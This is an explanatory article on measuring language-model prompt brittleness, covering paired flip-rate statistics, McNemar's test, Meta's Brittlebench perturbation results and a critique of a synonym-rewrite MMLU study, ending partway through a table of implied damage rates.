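# Measuring how easily a language model's answers change when a prompt is reworded: the design of a black-box brittleness benchmark

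## What a paired brittleness test measures

A large language model sometimes answers a question correctly but gets it wrong when the prompt, the text it receives, asks the same thing in different words. Researchers call this brittleness, or prompt sensitivity. A brittleness benchmark sends a model questions with known answers, sends the same questions again in altered form, and measures how often the answer changes and how far accuracy falls. An ordinary benchmark usually asks each question in a single wording, so its score doesn't measure how much the result depends on that wording.

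### One question, asked twice

Suppose a dataset contains the question "Which planet has the shortest year?" with the options (A) Venus, (B) Mercury, (C) Mars and (D) Earth. The answer the dataset records as correct, B, is the item's gold label. The question, its options and an instruction to reply with one letter form the base prompt. A variant might ask "Which planet takes the least time to go round the Sun?" and keep the same options and instruction. This rewording is label-preserving because Mercury is still the right answer.

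For each item, the software that runs the test, called the harness, sends the model the base prompt in one call and the variant in another. It makes these calls through the model's API, the interface that programs use to send prompts to a model on a company's servers. Each call is a separate conversation because a model given its earlier answer might just repeat it. A grader, here a rule that compares the letter in each reply with the gold label, then marks the replies. If the replies are "B" and "C" and the gold label is "B", the grader marks the first right and the second wrong. The harness keeps both answers and both marks.

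The test is black-box, meaning that it uses only the text sent to the model and the text that comes back. Someone who holds the model's weights can see more, such as the probability the model gives to each option, and could watch the preference for Mercury weaken before the answer changes. Users of a commercial API often cannot. In a Google forum post, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a developer reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash return no log probabilities, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash did. According to OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion*, support for parameters differs between models, especially newer reasoning models. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *Request for Compatibility Matrix* adds that reasoning models generally accept no sampling parameters, so a tester cannot turn the randomness down.

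Counting changed answers, which requires only a model's text, may capture much of what its probabilities would show. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with compressed copies of themselves, using both the share of answers that switched between right and wrong and the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. On MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.981. Compression changes a model's arithmetic and leaves the prompt alone, so this result may not carry over to rewording.

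### Each item as its own control

A paired test puts both the base wording and the altered wording to the same questions. Giving each wording its own 500 questions would halve the number of calls, but a gap in accuracy might then mean only that one batch was harder. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of two exam candidates. If one scores 50% on this year's exam and the other scores 60% on last year's, last year's exam may have been easier. The same ten-point gap is stronger evidence of a difference between the candidates when both take the same exam. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, compare pairing to measuring the same patients before and after a treatment.

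Pairing makes smaller differences detectable. Wang calculates that on HumanEval, a small set of 164 programming problems, two models near 50% accuracy must differ by about 11 points to reach statistical significance if the analysis ignores the pairing. With pairing, 8 points are typically enough. Wang compares different models. A model compared with itself under another wording will usually agree more often than two different models do, which further reduces the difference needed. Pairing controls for the difficulty of the question, but not for random variation between identical calls or for a rewrite that damages the question.

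### Three rates from one table

With 1,000 items, each pair of marks falls into one of four cells.

| | Variant right | Variant wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Base prompt right** | 780 | 70 | 850 |
| **Base prompt wrong** | 40 | 110 | 150 |
| **Total** | 820 | 180 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is 85% on the base prompts and 82% on the variants. Write *b* for the 70 items that went from right to wrong, *c* for the 40 that went from wrong to right, and *N* for the number of items. The accuracy drop is then

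(*b* − *c*) / *N* = (70 − 40) / 1,000 = 3 percentage points.

The 40 improvements have cancelled 40 of the 70 losses. Counting both directions gives the rate of correctness flips:

(*b* + *c*) / *N* = (70 + 40) / 1,000 = 11%.

The table doesn't show whether the model changed its answer on the 110 items it got wrong both times. On some it gave the same wrong answer twice, and on others it gave two different ones, such as Venus and then Mars. If it changed its answer on 45 of them, the two answers differ on 70 + 40 + 45 = 155 items, and the disagreement rate is 15.5%.

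These three figures always come in the same order of size. For any two counts, the difference between them is at most their sum, so the absolute drop can never exceed the flip rate. The two are equal only when every flip goes the same way. An item that is right in one form and wrong in the other must also have received two different answers, so the flip rate can never exceed the disagreement rate. Those two are equal when the model repeats its mistakes exactly, and on true-or-false questions they have to be, because there is only one wrong answer to give. (If the variant reorders the options, the harness has to compare what the letters stand for.)

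The conditional flip rate is the share of answers right on the base prompt that become wrong after rewording. It equals *b* divided by the number of items right on the base prompt, here 70/850, or 8.2%. It is the better figure for comparing models of different accuracy, since a less accurate model has fewer right answers to lose. The corresponding rate for recoveries, the share of wrong answers that become right, is 40/150, or 27%.

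The less favorable wording still corrected 40 answers. Dutta and colleagues found that compressing a model also corrects some answers, and they traced this to the margin between the probabilities of the model's top two options. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on MMLU, that margin averaged 0.758 when the answer was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. Wrong answers are therefore easier to change. One form of 4-bit compression changed 13.2% of them but only 5.0% of the right ones. With four options, a changed wrong answer has roughly a one-in-three chance or better of becoming right. Rewording plausibly works in a similar way, and if it does, a steady accuracy score is weak evidence that the individual answers are steady.

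Papers define "flip" differently. Dutta and colleagues use it for changes between right and wrong answers, and use "AllFlips" for a count that also includes changes from one wrong answer to another. On MMLU, the wider count was 43% higher, close to the relative increase from 11% to 15.5% in the example. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), which also studies compression, calls any change in the top answer a flip, so its flip rate corresponds to the disagreement rate here.

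### Testing the drop

Three points on 1,000 items could be an accident of which questions the dataset happens to contain. The standard check is a test that the statistician McNemar published in 1947. If rewording had no systematic effect on accuracy, a flipped item would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a tossed coin. Of 110 flips about 55 should then be losses, and the table has 70. McNemar's statistic measures that imbalance:

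(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = 30² / 110 = 8.2.

Under the coin-toss assumption, the statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, and the probability *p* of a value at least this large is about 0.004. The calculation leaves out the 780 and the 110 because, as *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) notes, pairs on which both measurements agree carry no information about a difference between them. That paper applies a continuity correction, which subtracts 1 from the absolute difference before squaring. Here the correction lowers the statistic to 7.6 and raises *p* to about 0.006.

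The chi-squared curve is a poor approximation when flips are few. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) switches to exact binomial probabilities below 25 flips, which is a sensible rule to copy. In *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), 8 of 20 items changed for the better and 1 for the worse. The exact two-sided *p*-value is the probability that nine fair coin tosses split 8–1 or more unevenly, which is 20/512, or 0.039. A two-sided test suits brittleness because a new wording can help as well as hurt. Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided test because they look only for damage from compression.

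A *p*-value does not give the size of the effect, so the drop needs an interval as well. Score each item +1 if it went from right to wrong, −1 if it went from wrong to right, and 0 otherwise. The mean of these scores is the drop, 0.03. Their variance is

(*b* + *c*)/*N* − ((*b* − *c*)/*N*)² = 0.11 − 0.0009 = 0.1091.

The standard error is the square root of 0.1091/1,000, or 1.04 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of 3.0 ± 2.05 points, from about 0.95 to 5.05.

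An analyst who treated 85% and 82% as results from two unrelated samples would add the two variances, 0.1275 and 0.1476, and get a difference of 3.0 ± 3.25 points. That interval includes zero, so the analyst would mistake a real effect for noise. The unpaired method would need about two and a half times as many items to match the precision of the paired one. The loss of precision can be greater. Kübler and colleagues calculate that at 50% accuracy and a 10% flip rate, the unpaired method overstates the standard error by a factor of about 2.2. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) likewise recommends analyzing the differences on individual questions whenever two models take the same test.

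The same three-point drop can come from very different models. In each row below, base accuracy is 85% on 1,000 items.

| Right then wrong | Wrong then right | Flip rate | McNemar statistic | *p* | Drop, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 3% | 30.0 | below 0.001 | 3.0 ± 1.06 |
| 70 | 40 | 11% | 8.2 | 0.004 | 3.0 ± 2.05 |
| 150 | 120 | 27% | 3.3 | 0.07 | 3.0 ± 3.22 |

The model in the bottom row is the most brittle but has the least significant result. McNemar's test measures whether flips go in one direction more often than the other, so a model with many perfectly balanced flips would have a test statistic of zero. A high *p*-value is therefore not evidence of stability, which has to be judged from the flip rate.

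Kübler and colleagues also recommend removing items that are unlikely to flip, since these cost money and add nothing to the test. This is good advice for detecting a difference, but it inflates measures of brittleness. Keeping only the 110 flipped items in the example leaves McNemar's statistic at 8.2 but raises the drop to 27 points and the flip rate to 100%.

All these formulas assume one variant per item. With ten paraphrases of each question, the 10,000 pairs are not independent, because if one paraphrase of a question changes the model's answer, others are likely to change it too. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles this by resampling whole questions, each with all its paraphrases, and a brittleness benchmark can compute its intervals the same way.

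### Where the design came from

Paired tests predate chatbots. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) borrowed the idea from software engineering, where testers check a program by changing its input in ways that should not affect the output. Their toolkit, CheckList, included such "invariance tests" for language software. One test swapped place names in tweets to airlines and checked whether sentiment classifiers from Microsoft, Google and Amazon changed their answers. The classifiers, which the researchers reached through paid APIs, did so in 7.0% to 20.8% of cases, depending on the service. The tests needed no gold labels, because a failure was a disagreement between two answers that should have matched.

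With large language models, researchers turned from varying the input to varying the instructions around it. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) kept the words of each prompt and varied the separators, spacing and capital letters. They ran 53 tasks in ten formats each and reported the spread, which is accuracy in the best format minus accuracy in the worst. The median spread was 7.5 points, and the largest, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. GPT-3.5, which they tested through its API, reached 56. A spread differs from a drop because it compares the best and worst of many formats, and it can grow but not shrink as testers try more of them.

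In *State of What Art?* (2024), Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues collected thousands of reworded instructions for 39 tasks and ran 20 models on them, for about 6.5 million instances in all. In the instruction "Write a word that excludes the letter" followed by a given letter, changing "excludes" to "lacks" raised Flan-T5-XL's score from 19% to 81% but lowered the smaller Flan-T5-large's from 54% to 12%. The better wording therefore depended on the model, and the ranking of models often depended on which paraphrase the tester used.

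Sclar's and Mizrahi's teams compared accuracy over whole datasets, where answers that flip from right to wrong cancel those that flip from wrong to right. In *What Did I Do Wrong?*, Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024) returned to scoring individual items and, like CheckList, used no gold labels. Their "sensitivity" is the entropy of the distribution of a model's answers to one item under many rephrasings, divided by the maximum possible entropy. It is 0 when all the answers agree and 1 when they spread evenly over every class. With four options and only a base prompt and one variant, an item scores 0.5 if the answers differ and 0 if they match, so average sensitivity is half the disagreement rate.

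Errica and colleagues used the measure to find faults. When Llama 3 sorted questions by the type of answer they call for, it was most sensitive on questions about dates. The team then added a sentence to the prompt saying that dates belong to the class "Number". For a question about the Hindenburg crash, sensitivity fell from 0.67 to 0.08 and correct answers rose from 17 to 29 out of 30. But the measure is not enough on its own, because a model that always gives the same class, whatever the question, has a sensitivity of zero.

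*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) extends the inequality between drop and flip rate to any number of templates. The gap between the best and worst template over a dataset cannot exceed the average gap within single items. In the worked example those gaps are 3 and 11 points, so a dataset-level comparison misses 73% of the variation. Across 11 datasets and four fine-tuned models of up to 8 billion parameters, Sadrieh found that it missed 54% on average, but only 15% on HellaSwag, where a few templates did badly on nearly every item.

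Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) question whether brittleness needs to be measured separately from accuracy. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, they ran nine models on six datasets in 24 configurations and counted the items on which all 24 answers agreed. Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in that count. On IMDB, a set of film reviews where every model scored 95% to 97%, agreement ranged from 81% to 94%. They conclude that models become robust on a task as they master it.

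Part of that link is arithmetic, because at least one of the two answers in a flip must be wrong, so the flip rate cannot exceed the sum of the two error rates. If a model is 97% accurate on both forms of the prompt, the flip rate cannot exceed 6%. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues allow for this with a chance baseline, which predicts agreement of only 33% to 54% on IMDB. But the baseline treats the 24 answers to an item as independent, and items that are hard under one prompt tend to be hard under the others, so it is not very hard to beat. The researchers also left out closed models, for which a black-box test is often the only option.

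## Brittlebench: rule-based edits applied to existing benchmarks

For Meta's *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) took six existing multiple-choice tests, altered the questions in fifteen ways, and ran two commercial and six open-weight models on the altered versions. The tests are MMLU, ARC (school science), TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions), MathQA (math word problems), GPQA (graduate-level science) and LogiQA (logical reasoning). The figures here come from the October 2026 revision, which gives the largest loss as 12% in the abstract and about 21% in the conclusion.

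### Fifteen edits and their settings

Six of the edits work on words by introducing typos, deleting stop words (common words such as "of"), putting spaces around punctuation, inserting runs of spaces, merging neighboring words, or splitting words in two. Three more pad the prompt at both ends with quotation marks, spaces, or line breaks. A group called prompt augmentation adds a persona or an emotional appeal, or applies what the researchers call augmented paraphrasing. For the last three edits, GPT-4o paraphrased the prompt by changing the vocabulary, by changing the sentence structure, or with no limit on what it could change.

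The rule-based edits have adjustable settings, and the main results use these defaults:

| Edit | Default |
|---|---|
| Typos | Each word has a 50% chance of a typo, and at least one word changes |
| Padding | Five characters before the text and five after it |
| Runs of spaces | A 10% chance, after a given character, of inserting 1 to 10 spaces |
| Splits and merges | Each word has a 30% chance, with a minimum length of two characters |

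These edits are heavy. If the spacing rule runs over every character, a 200-character question gains about 110 spaces. The typo, split and merge rules call functions from augly, an open-source library for altering text, which by default puts typos in 30% of words. Its typo function mixes dictionary misspellings, slips to a neighboring key, and dropped, added or swapped letters. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), a French benchmark, edits more lightly, with keyboard typos in 5% or 10% of words.

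Losses "under typos" are therefore not comparable across studies. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, makes this complaint and offers a library of 68 named edits as a remedy. The library's rule-based edits always produce the same output given the same text, settings and random seed. The library can also call ten of Brittlebench's edits directly, so a tester can reuse them without the rest of the benchmark.

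Brittlebench is a thin wrapper around lm-evaluation-harness, EleutherAI's open-source test software, which is distributed as *lm eval* and supports commercial APIs. The wrapper edits the questions, and the harness then runs and scores the task as usual, so the edits work with any text benchmark the harness includes. For multiple-choice questions, a system instruction lets the model reason first and tells it to put its final choice inside an answer tag. A filter reads only what is inside the tag, so a model that picks the right option but omits the tag gets no credit.

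The typo rule leaves equations and mathematical expressions alone. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested typos without this protection in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, swapping adjacent characters in 10% of the words in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. When a swap landed on a numeral, 77% of previously right answers became wrong, against 33% otherwise. But a swap that turns 48 into 84 creates a new, sensible problem, and a model that solves it correctly will be marked wrong, so the test itself causes some of these errors.

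Brittlebench has a similar problem on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. Word-level edits cut Llama 3.3 70B from 47.6% to 1.8% and Qwen 32B from 37.2% to 0.9%. The models had copied the damaged text into their programs, with lines such as "return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)", which cannot run. Copying the damage is a real failure, but a score near zero is weak evidence of whether the models understood the task. Two papers restrict their edits with rules that are easy to adopt. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) avoids the problem by confining typos to the docstring, the plain-language description inside the code. *Small Edits* protects numbers, task markers and, in questions about the meaning of a word, the word itself.

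### Checking the edited questions

Romanou and colleagues count an edit as meaning-preserving if the gold label stays correct and the question still contains everything needed to answer it. They checked the four riskiest edits: typos, deleted stop words, merges and splits. For each combination of benchmark and edit, three expert annotators judged 35 pairs of original and altered questions, 840 in total. GPT-5 then judged 100 pairs per combination, 2,400 in total, and found five failures (0.2%). In these failures, the edit affected a word or symbol essential to the question's logic. For example, splitting "greater than" can break a comparison, and deleting "of" or "to" can make a relation between quantities ambiguous.

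The agreement figures suggest that the human annotators found more damage than GPT-5 did. The annotators agreed with one another on 89.2% of judgments. If 89.2% is the average agreement between two annotators, they disagreed on 10.8%. In each disagreement, one of the two marked the question as damaged, so the average annotator must have marked at least 5.4% as damaged. The humans agreed with GPT-5 on 94.0% of judgments, and since GPT-5 marked almost nothing as damaged, this also implies a human rate of around 6%. The researchers may have planted some bad examples in the sample, as they did when they checked the paraphrases. If they didn't, the human estimate of damage is closer to one in twenty than to one in five hundred.

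A damage rate of 5% would matter. A model with a base accuracy of 79% that could only guess on damaged questions, getting 25% of them right, would lose 0.05 × (79 − 25) = 2.7 points without being brittle. By comparison, Claude Opus 4.5, whose base accuracy is 78.6%, lost 4.3 points to typos.

Tran also had a model judge perturber's word-level edits, and it accepted only 74% as having the same meaning. However, that test used just six source texts, and keeping the same meaning is a stricter requirement than keeping the gold label correct. For example, the edited question "Which planets orbit is shortest" is worse English than the original but has the same answer.

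### What the models lost

The table gives the largest drop within each group of edits, in percentage points, averaged over the six tests. The prompts were zero-shot, meaning they contained no worked examples. GPT-5 ran with minimal thinking.

| Model | Base accuracy | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.64 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
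| GPT-5 | 73.97 | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen 32B | 81.53 | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Qwen 8B | 78.50 | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.41 | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.48 | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

Word-level edits lowered every model's score by 6 to 10 points. Typos caused the largest drop for most models, but runs of spaces caused a larger one for Claude and Llama 3.1 8B. Paraphrasing changes far more of the text but lowered most models' scores by less than a point. GPT-5 was the exception. Ten of the fifteen edits, from a space before a comma to a full paraphrase, lowered its score by 3.5 to 5.7 points, while padding had almost no effect. Such similar drops from such different edits suggest a shared cause other than the particular wording, though it isn't clear what.

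The models differ most in how they respond to padding. Adding five quotation marks to each end of the prompt lowered accuracy by 16.5 points for Qwen 8B, but by 7.2 for the smaller Qwen 4B and 4.6 for the larger Qwen 32B, so size alone does not explain the effect. Padding with spaces raised Claude's accuracy by 1.5 points.

Some of these losses are probably replies the filter could not parse. Llama 3.1 8B scored 21.9% with quotation marks around the prompt, and 10.7% when the prompt also included worked examples. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so a model that falls that far below chance has most likely stopped putting an option in the answer tag. On GSM8K, Llama 3.3 70B scored 53.8% on the unaltered problems, while Zhu and colleagues got 95% from the same model on 100 unaltered problems. Prompt augmentation raised the 53.8% by 11.8 points, but with a baseline so far below what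 the model can do, the gain may only mean that the edit led the model to use the expected format more often.

Romanou and colleagues also applied edits two at a time, to Qwen3-8B on MMLU. Some pairs cut accuracy by about 45%, far more than either edit alone, and the order mattered. In Tran's example, capitalizing each word of "hello world" and then merging the words gives "HelloWorld", while the reverse order gives a different result. The human and model checks covered only single edits, so nobody knows how many of the doubly edited questions were still answerable.

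Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, helped Claude Opus 4.5 only a little. Three word-level edits lowered its score by 2.79 points when it answered directly and by 2.38 points when it reasoned first. In the main results, the same edits lowered its score by an average of 5.1 points. Unreadable replies may account for part of this larger loss because the chain-of-thought analysis, unlike the main results, leaves out questions where the software could not extract an answer.

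The team also had GPT-5 grade the written reasoning. The reasoning scores fell slightly under the edits, and correct answers came with better-rated reasoning. The team told GPT-5 to ignore whether the model got the question right, but the grading prompt included the correct answer, so GPT-5 could still have marked down reasoning that led to a wrong answer.

All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, but the few tests of later models show that typos still lower accuracy. Zhu and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on 100 questions from each of four datasets, with one letter changed to a neighboring key in 10% of words. Accuracy fell by 9.3 points with reasoning off and by 14.7 points with reasoning set to high. This is the opposite of the chain-of-thought result for Claude. However, the 5.4-point difference is based on only 400 questions, and its standard error is at least 2.3 points if the errors under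 the two settings are independent. Damaged numerals may also account for some of GPT-5.4's losses on GSM8K.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on Korean exam questions. Errors in jamo, the letters that make up Korean syllable blocks, lowered its accuracy more than missing spaces did, as with the other models in the study. Regenerating the whole benchmark with two new random seeds changed average accuracy by at most 0.07 points, so it made little difference which syllables contained the typos. This is mildly reassuring for Brittlebench, which applies each edit to a question once.

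### Changed rankings

A single edit changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. Tran restates this as a reversal between two models in 63% of cases, which is a much stronger claim because six models form fifteen pairs, and the ranking counts as changed if any pair swaps places.

The rank correlations give a better idea of the size of the change. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and one swap between neighbors among six models gives 0.94. In zero-shot tests, adding spaces around punctuation gave an average correlation of 0.91, equivalent to one or two such swaps, although it moved no open-weight model's average accuracy by more than 1.1 points. Small shifts can reorder models with similar starting scores, and the two 70-billion-parameter Llamas start 1.7 points apart. Sending the unaltered questions a second time might also reorder some of these models. Padding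 with quotation marks gave a correlation of 0.67 and padding with line breaks gave 0.63, which are harder to explain as swaps between models with similar scores.

### Item difficulty and prompt sensitivity

Brittlebench's most ambitious measure splits the variation in a model's marks into the part due to some questions being harder than others, whatever their wording, and the part due to rewording the same question. The researchers call the share of the total variation that is due to rewording the brittleness score.

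Score each answer 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Let *p* be the share of an item's versions that the model answers correctly, and let *m* be the average of *p* over all items, which is the overall accuracy. The variance of a set of zeros and ones is the share of ones times the share of zeros, so the total variance is *m*(1 − *m*), and the variance within one item is *p*(1 − *p*). The split is then

*m*(1 − *m*) = average of (*p* − *m*)² + average of *p*(1 − *p*).

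The first term on the right is item difficulty, and the second is prompt sensitivity. The first equals the average of *p*² minus *m*², and the second equals *m* minus the average of *p*². Adding them cancels the average of *p*² and leaves *m* − *m*², which confirms the identity.

Suppose a model answers four items correctly in 100%, 100%, 50% and 0% of their versions. Its overall accuracy is 62.5%, so the total variance is 0.625 × 0.375 = 0.234. Only on the third item does correctness change with wording. That item's variance is 0.25, which averages to 0.0625 over the four items. The prompt share is therefore 0.0625/0.234, or 27%.

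Removing the item the model always gets wrong raises accuracy to 83.3% and lowers the total variance to 0.139, while the prompt component becomes 0.25/3 = 0.083. The prompt share more than doubles, to 60%, although none of the model's answers have changed.

This makes the share of variance due to prompt wording hard to compare across benchmarks. Romanou and colleagues found that prompt sensitivity accounts for more than half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA, while item difficulty dominates on the other four tests. They attribute this to saturation, meaning that once models have similar knowledge of a subject, they differ mainly in how well they handle the surface features of the text. That may be right, but a test with a broad mix of very easy and impossible questions will have a low prompt share even if the model is just as unsteady on the questions in between.

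Two models can also get the same brittleness score on the same test even if one changes between right and wrong answers much more often. If you draw two versions of an item at random, the chance that one is right and the other wrong is 2*p*(1 − *p*). The prompt component is therefore half the average rate of correctness flips, and the brittleness score divides it by *m*(1 − *m*), which depends only on accuracy. A model with 95% accuracy and a flip rate of 4.75% gets a score of 50%, and so does a model with 50% accuracy and a flip rate of 25%, about five times as high. This helps explain why the commercial models in Brittlebench have less variance overall, but prompts still account for more than a quarter of it, against roughly half for most of the open-weight models. A benchmark that reports the brittleness score should also report the flip rate.

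The score also depends on the edits. As Romanou and colleagues acknowledge, a more aggressive set would raise it automatically.

### One run per prompt

The full formula has a third term for run-to-run variation, the amount by which answers differ when the model gets exactly the same prompt again. Romanou and colleagues assume this term is close to zero because they run the models nearly deterministically. They made one call per item and version, so they could not measure it, and any such variation is counted in the prompt component. They therefore describe the prompt share as an upper bound.

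The bound could be loose. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of answering the third item in the example correctly, whatever the wording. It would still be right on about half of the item's versions, and the prompt share would still be about 27%, even though the wording had no effect. Wang compared many pairs of models and found that the noise from generating different answers to the same question typically exceeded the noise from the choice of questions. Testers therefore can't assume that run-to-run variation is negligible, especially for commercial reasoning models, whose randomness they often can't reduce.

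*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats the item, the prompt variant and the repetition as separate sources of variance. To estimate all three, a tester has to send at least some prompts more than once.

### The largest of several drops

Each drop in the results table is the largest in its group. One reason to report the largest drop is that a user sends a question in only one wording, which may be the bad one. But the largest of several noisy measurements is too high on average, even when every edit is harmless.

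Suppose six edits each flip 10% of the answers on 1,000 questions, with flips equally likely to go from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The true drop is zero for all six, and each measured drop has a standard error of √(0.10/1,000), or 1 point. The largest of six independent draws from a normal distribution averages 1.27 standard errors above the mean, so the reported drop, which is the largest of the six, would average about 1.3 points. With three edits, it would average 0.85 points. On 200 questions, these averages rise to 2.8 points for six edits and 1.9 for three. In practice, all the drops in a group are measured against the same base answers, so they tend to be correlated. A correlation of one half would shrink the excess by about 30%.

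Chance alone cannot explain word-level losses of 6 or 9 points averaged over six tests, but it could explain a good part of Claude's 0.38 under paraphrase. The word-level group is also at a disadvantage in any comparison, because it has six edits and the other groups have three.

The method also hides improvements. All three kinds of paraphrase raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, by between 1.8 and 3.2 points, but the table gives its drop as 0.00. The confidence intervals don't correct for any of this. The researchers computed them by resampling the six benchmarks, which gave a range of 4.1 to 17.2 points for GPT-5 under word-level edits. That range shows how much the result depends on the choice of benchmarks but leaves out the noise from questions and repeated calls.

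Romanou and colleagues publish the drop for each edit separately, and those figures are safer to quote. A tester who wants a worst case can pick the most damaging edit on half of the questions and measure its drop on the other half, so that luck in the choice doesn't inflate the result.

The bias is more serious for single questions. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) takes problems that a model solves every time in their original form and rewrites them in seven ways. It labels a problem "robust" if the largest drop in score is at most 10 points and "spurious" if it is at least 25. Since the original score is perfect, chance can only make the rewrites score lower than the original. For example, a model might solve a problem nine times out of ten in any wording, but happen to solve it every time in the original. With ten attempts at each of the seven rewrites, there is a 40% chance that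 at least one rewrite scores 7 out of 10 or worse, and the problem would then be labeled spurious even though its wording made no difference.

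## Synonym replacement on MMLU: when a rewrite damages the question

Most of Brittlebench's edits leave visibly broken text. Replacing words with synonyms produces clean English, which makes it harder to notice when the question itself has changed. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) replaced words with synonyms in three datasets and tested 23 models on the results. Accuracy on MMLU fell by 7.72 points on average, and they conclude that models depend heavily on surface wording. The published figures fit about as well with another explanation, that some of the rewritten questions had become unanswerable.

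### Two ways of rewriting

The team used 15,858 questions from MMLU, 1,000 from SQuAD, and all 135 from AMEGA. In SQuAD, the model copies its answer from a Wikipedia passage. AMEGA consists of open-ended questions about clinical cases. A compressed copy of Llama 3.3 70B did all the rewriting.

The prompt for the synonym versions required Llama to keep the meaning and any technical terms. Llama returned each new text with a list of the words it had replaced. It had to leave the answer in each SQuAD passage unchanged, but it could reword the answer options in MMLU.

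For the grammatical versions, a parser (a program that works out the structure of a sentence) first found the subject, object and other parts of each main clause. Rules then determined which of eight changes were possible. For example, an active sentence could be made passive only if it had a subject, a direct object and a main verb other than "have". If several changes were possible, the software picked one at random. Llama then wrote the new sentence.

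The paper illustrates both methods with a question about Abraham Maslow, the psychologist who held that some motives matter more for survival than others. The question asks which approach expresses this idea, and the answer is "Hierarchy of needs". The grammatical version rearranges the sentences and leaves the options alone. The synonym version changes every option:

| Original option | Synonym version |
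|---|---|
| Homeostatic regulation | Equilibrium regulation |
| Goal-setting | Objective-establishing |
| Expectancy-value | Anticipation-benefit |
| **Hierarchy of needs** | **Ladder of necessities** |

The rewrite replaces "Hierarchy of needs", the name of Maslow's theory, with "Ladder of necessities". Someone who knows the theory could probably still pick the right option, so the gold label is still correct, but the question now also tests whether they can decode the options. If the right answer had been expectancy-value, the name of another theory, even a psychologist might not have recognized it as "Anticipation-benefit". Llama replaced these terms despite its instructions, and the researchers chose this example to illustrate rewriting that preserves meaning. They report no human check of the rewritten questions.

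### What the models lost

On MMLU, replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.72 points on average, and grammatical changes lowered it by 1.64. The drop from synonyms was significant at *p* < 0.001 in McNemar's test for 22 of the 23 models. The exception was Gemma 3 270M, which scored 13.3% on the original questions, well below chance.

The difference between synonym and grammatical rewrites was smaller on the other datasets. On SQuAD, synonyms lowered F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, by 3.38 points, and grammatical changes lowered it by 2.72. On AMEGA, which is scored out of 50, the drops were 1.25 and 0.54 points. The gap was widest on the dataset where Llama could reword the correct answer, and small on the one where it had to keep the answer unchanged. The datasets differ in many other ways, so this only hints that rewording the answer widened the gap. The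 two methods also change different amounts of text. A synonym rewrite can replace most of the content words in a question, while a grammatical rewrite only rearranges main clauses and presumably leaves a sentence unchanged when none of the rules apply.

Larger models tended to lose more accuracy on MMLU. The correlation between the drop and the logarithm of model size was 0.84, which Kostić and colleagues take as evidence against the common assumption that larger models are more robust. The models' rankings barely changed, however. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly and −1 when one reverses the other, was 0.98. By the published accuracies, only two of 253 pairs changed places, with GPT-4.1 mini overtaking GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 3 4B overtaking Llama 3.2 3B.

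### How much damage would explain the drop

As in the estimate for Brittlebench, suppose that a model can only guess among the four options on damaged questions, which make up a share *c* of the total. If those questions were originally about as hard as the rest, then for a model with a base accuracy of *a* percent,

drop = *c* × (*a* − 25).

With *c* at 18%, a model that scores 85% loses 10.8 points, one that scores 60% loses 6.3, and one that was already guessing loses nothing. Every model moves the same fraction of the way toward 25%, so stronger models lose more but the order stays the same. The first model's lead over the second shrinks from 25 points to 20.5. Damage alone would therefore produce both of the patterns on MMLU.

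Kostić and colleagues do not make this calculation, but their results contain everything it needs. Dividing each model's drop by its accuracy above 25% gives the share of damaged questions that would account for the whole loss:

| Model | Base accuracy | Drop with synonyms | Implied *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 86.1 | 9.7 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.9 | 8.8 | 0.15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.4 | 9.3 | 0.17 |
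| Gemma 3 27B | 76.5 | 9.5 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 69.6 | 10.2 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3 4B | 66.0 | 9.7 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 | 8.1 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 38.8 | 2.7 | 0.20 |

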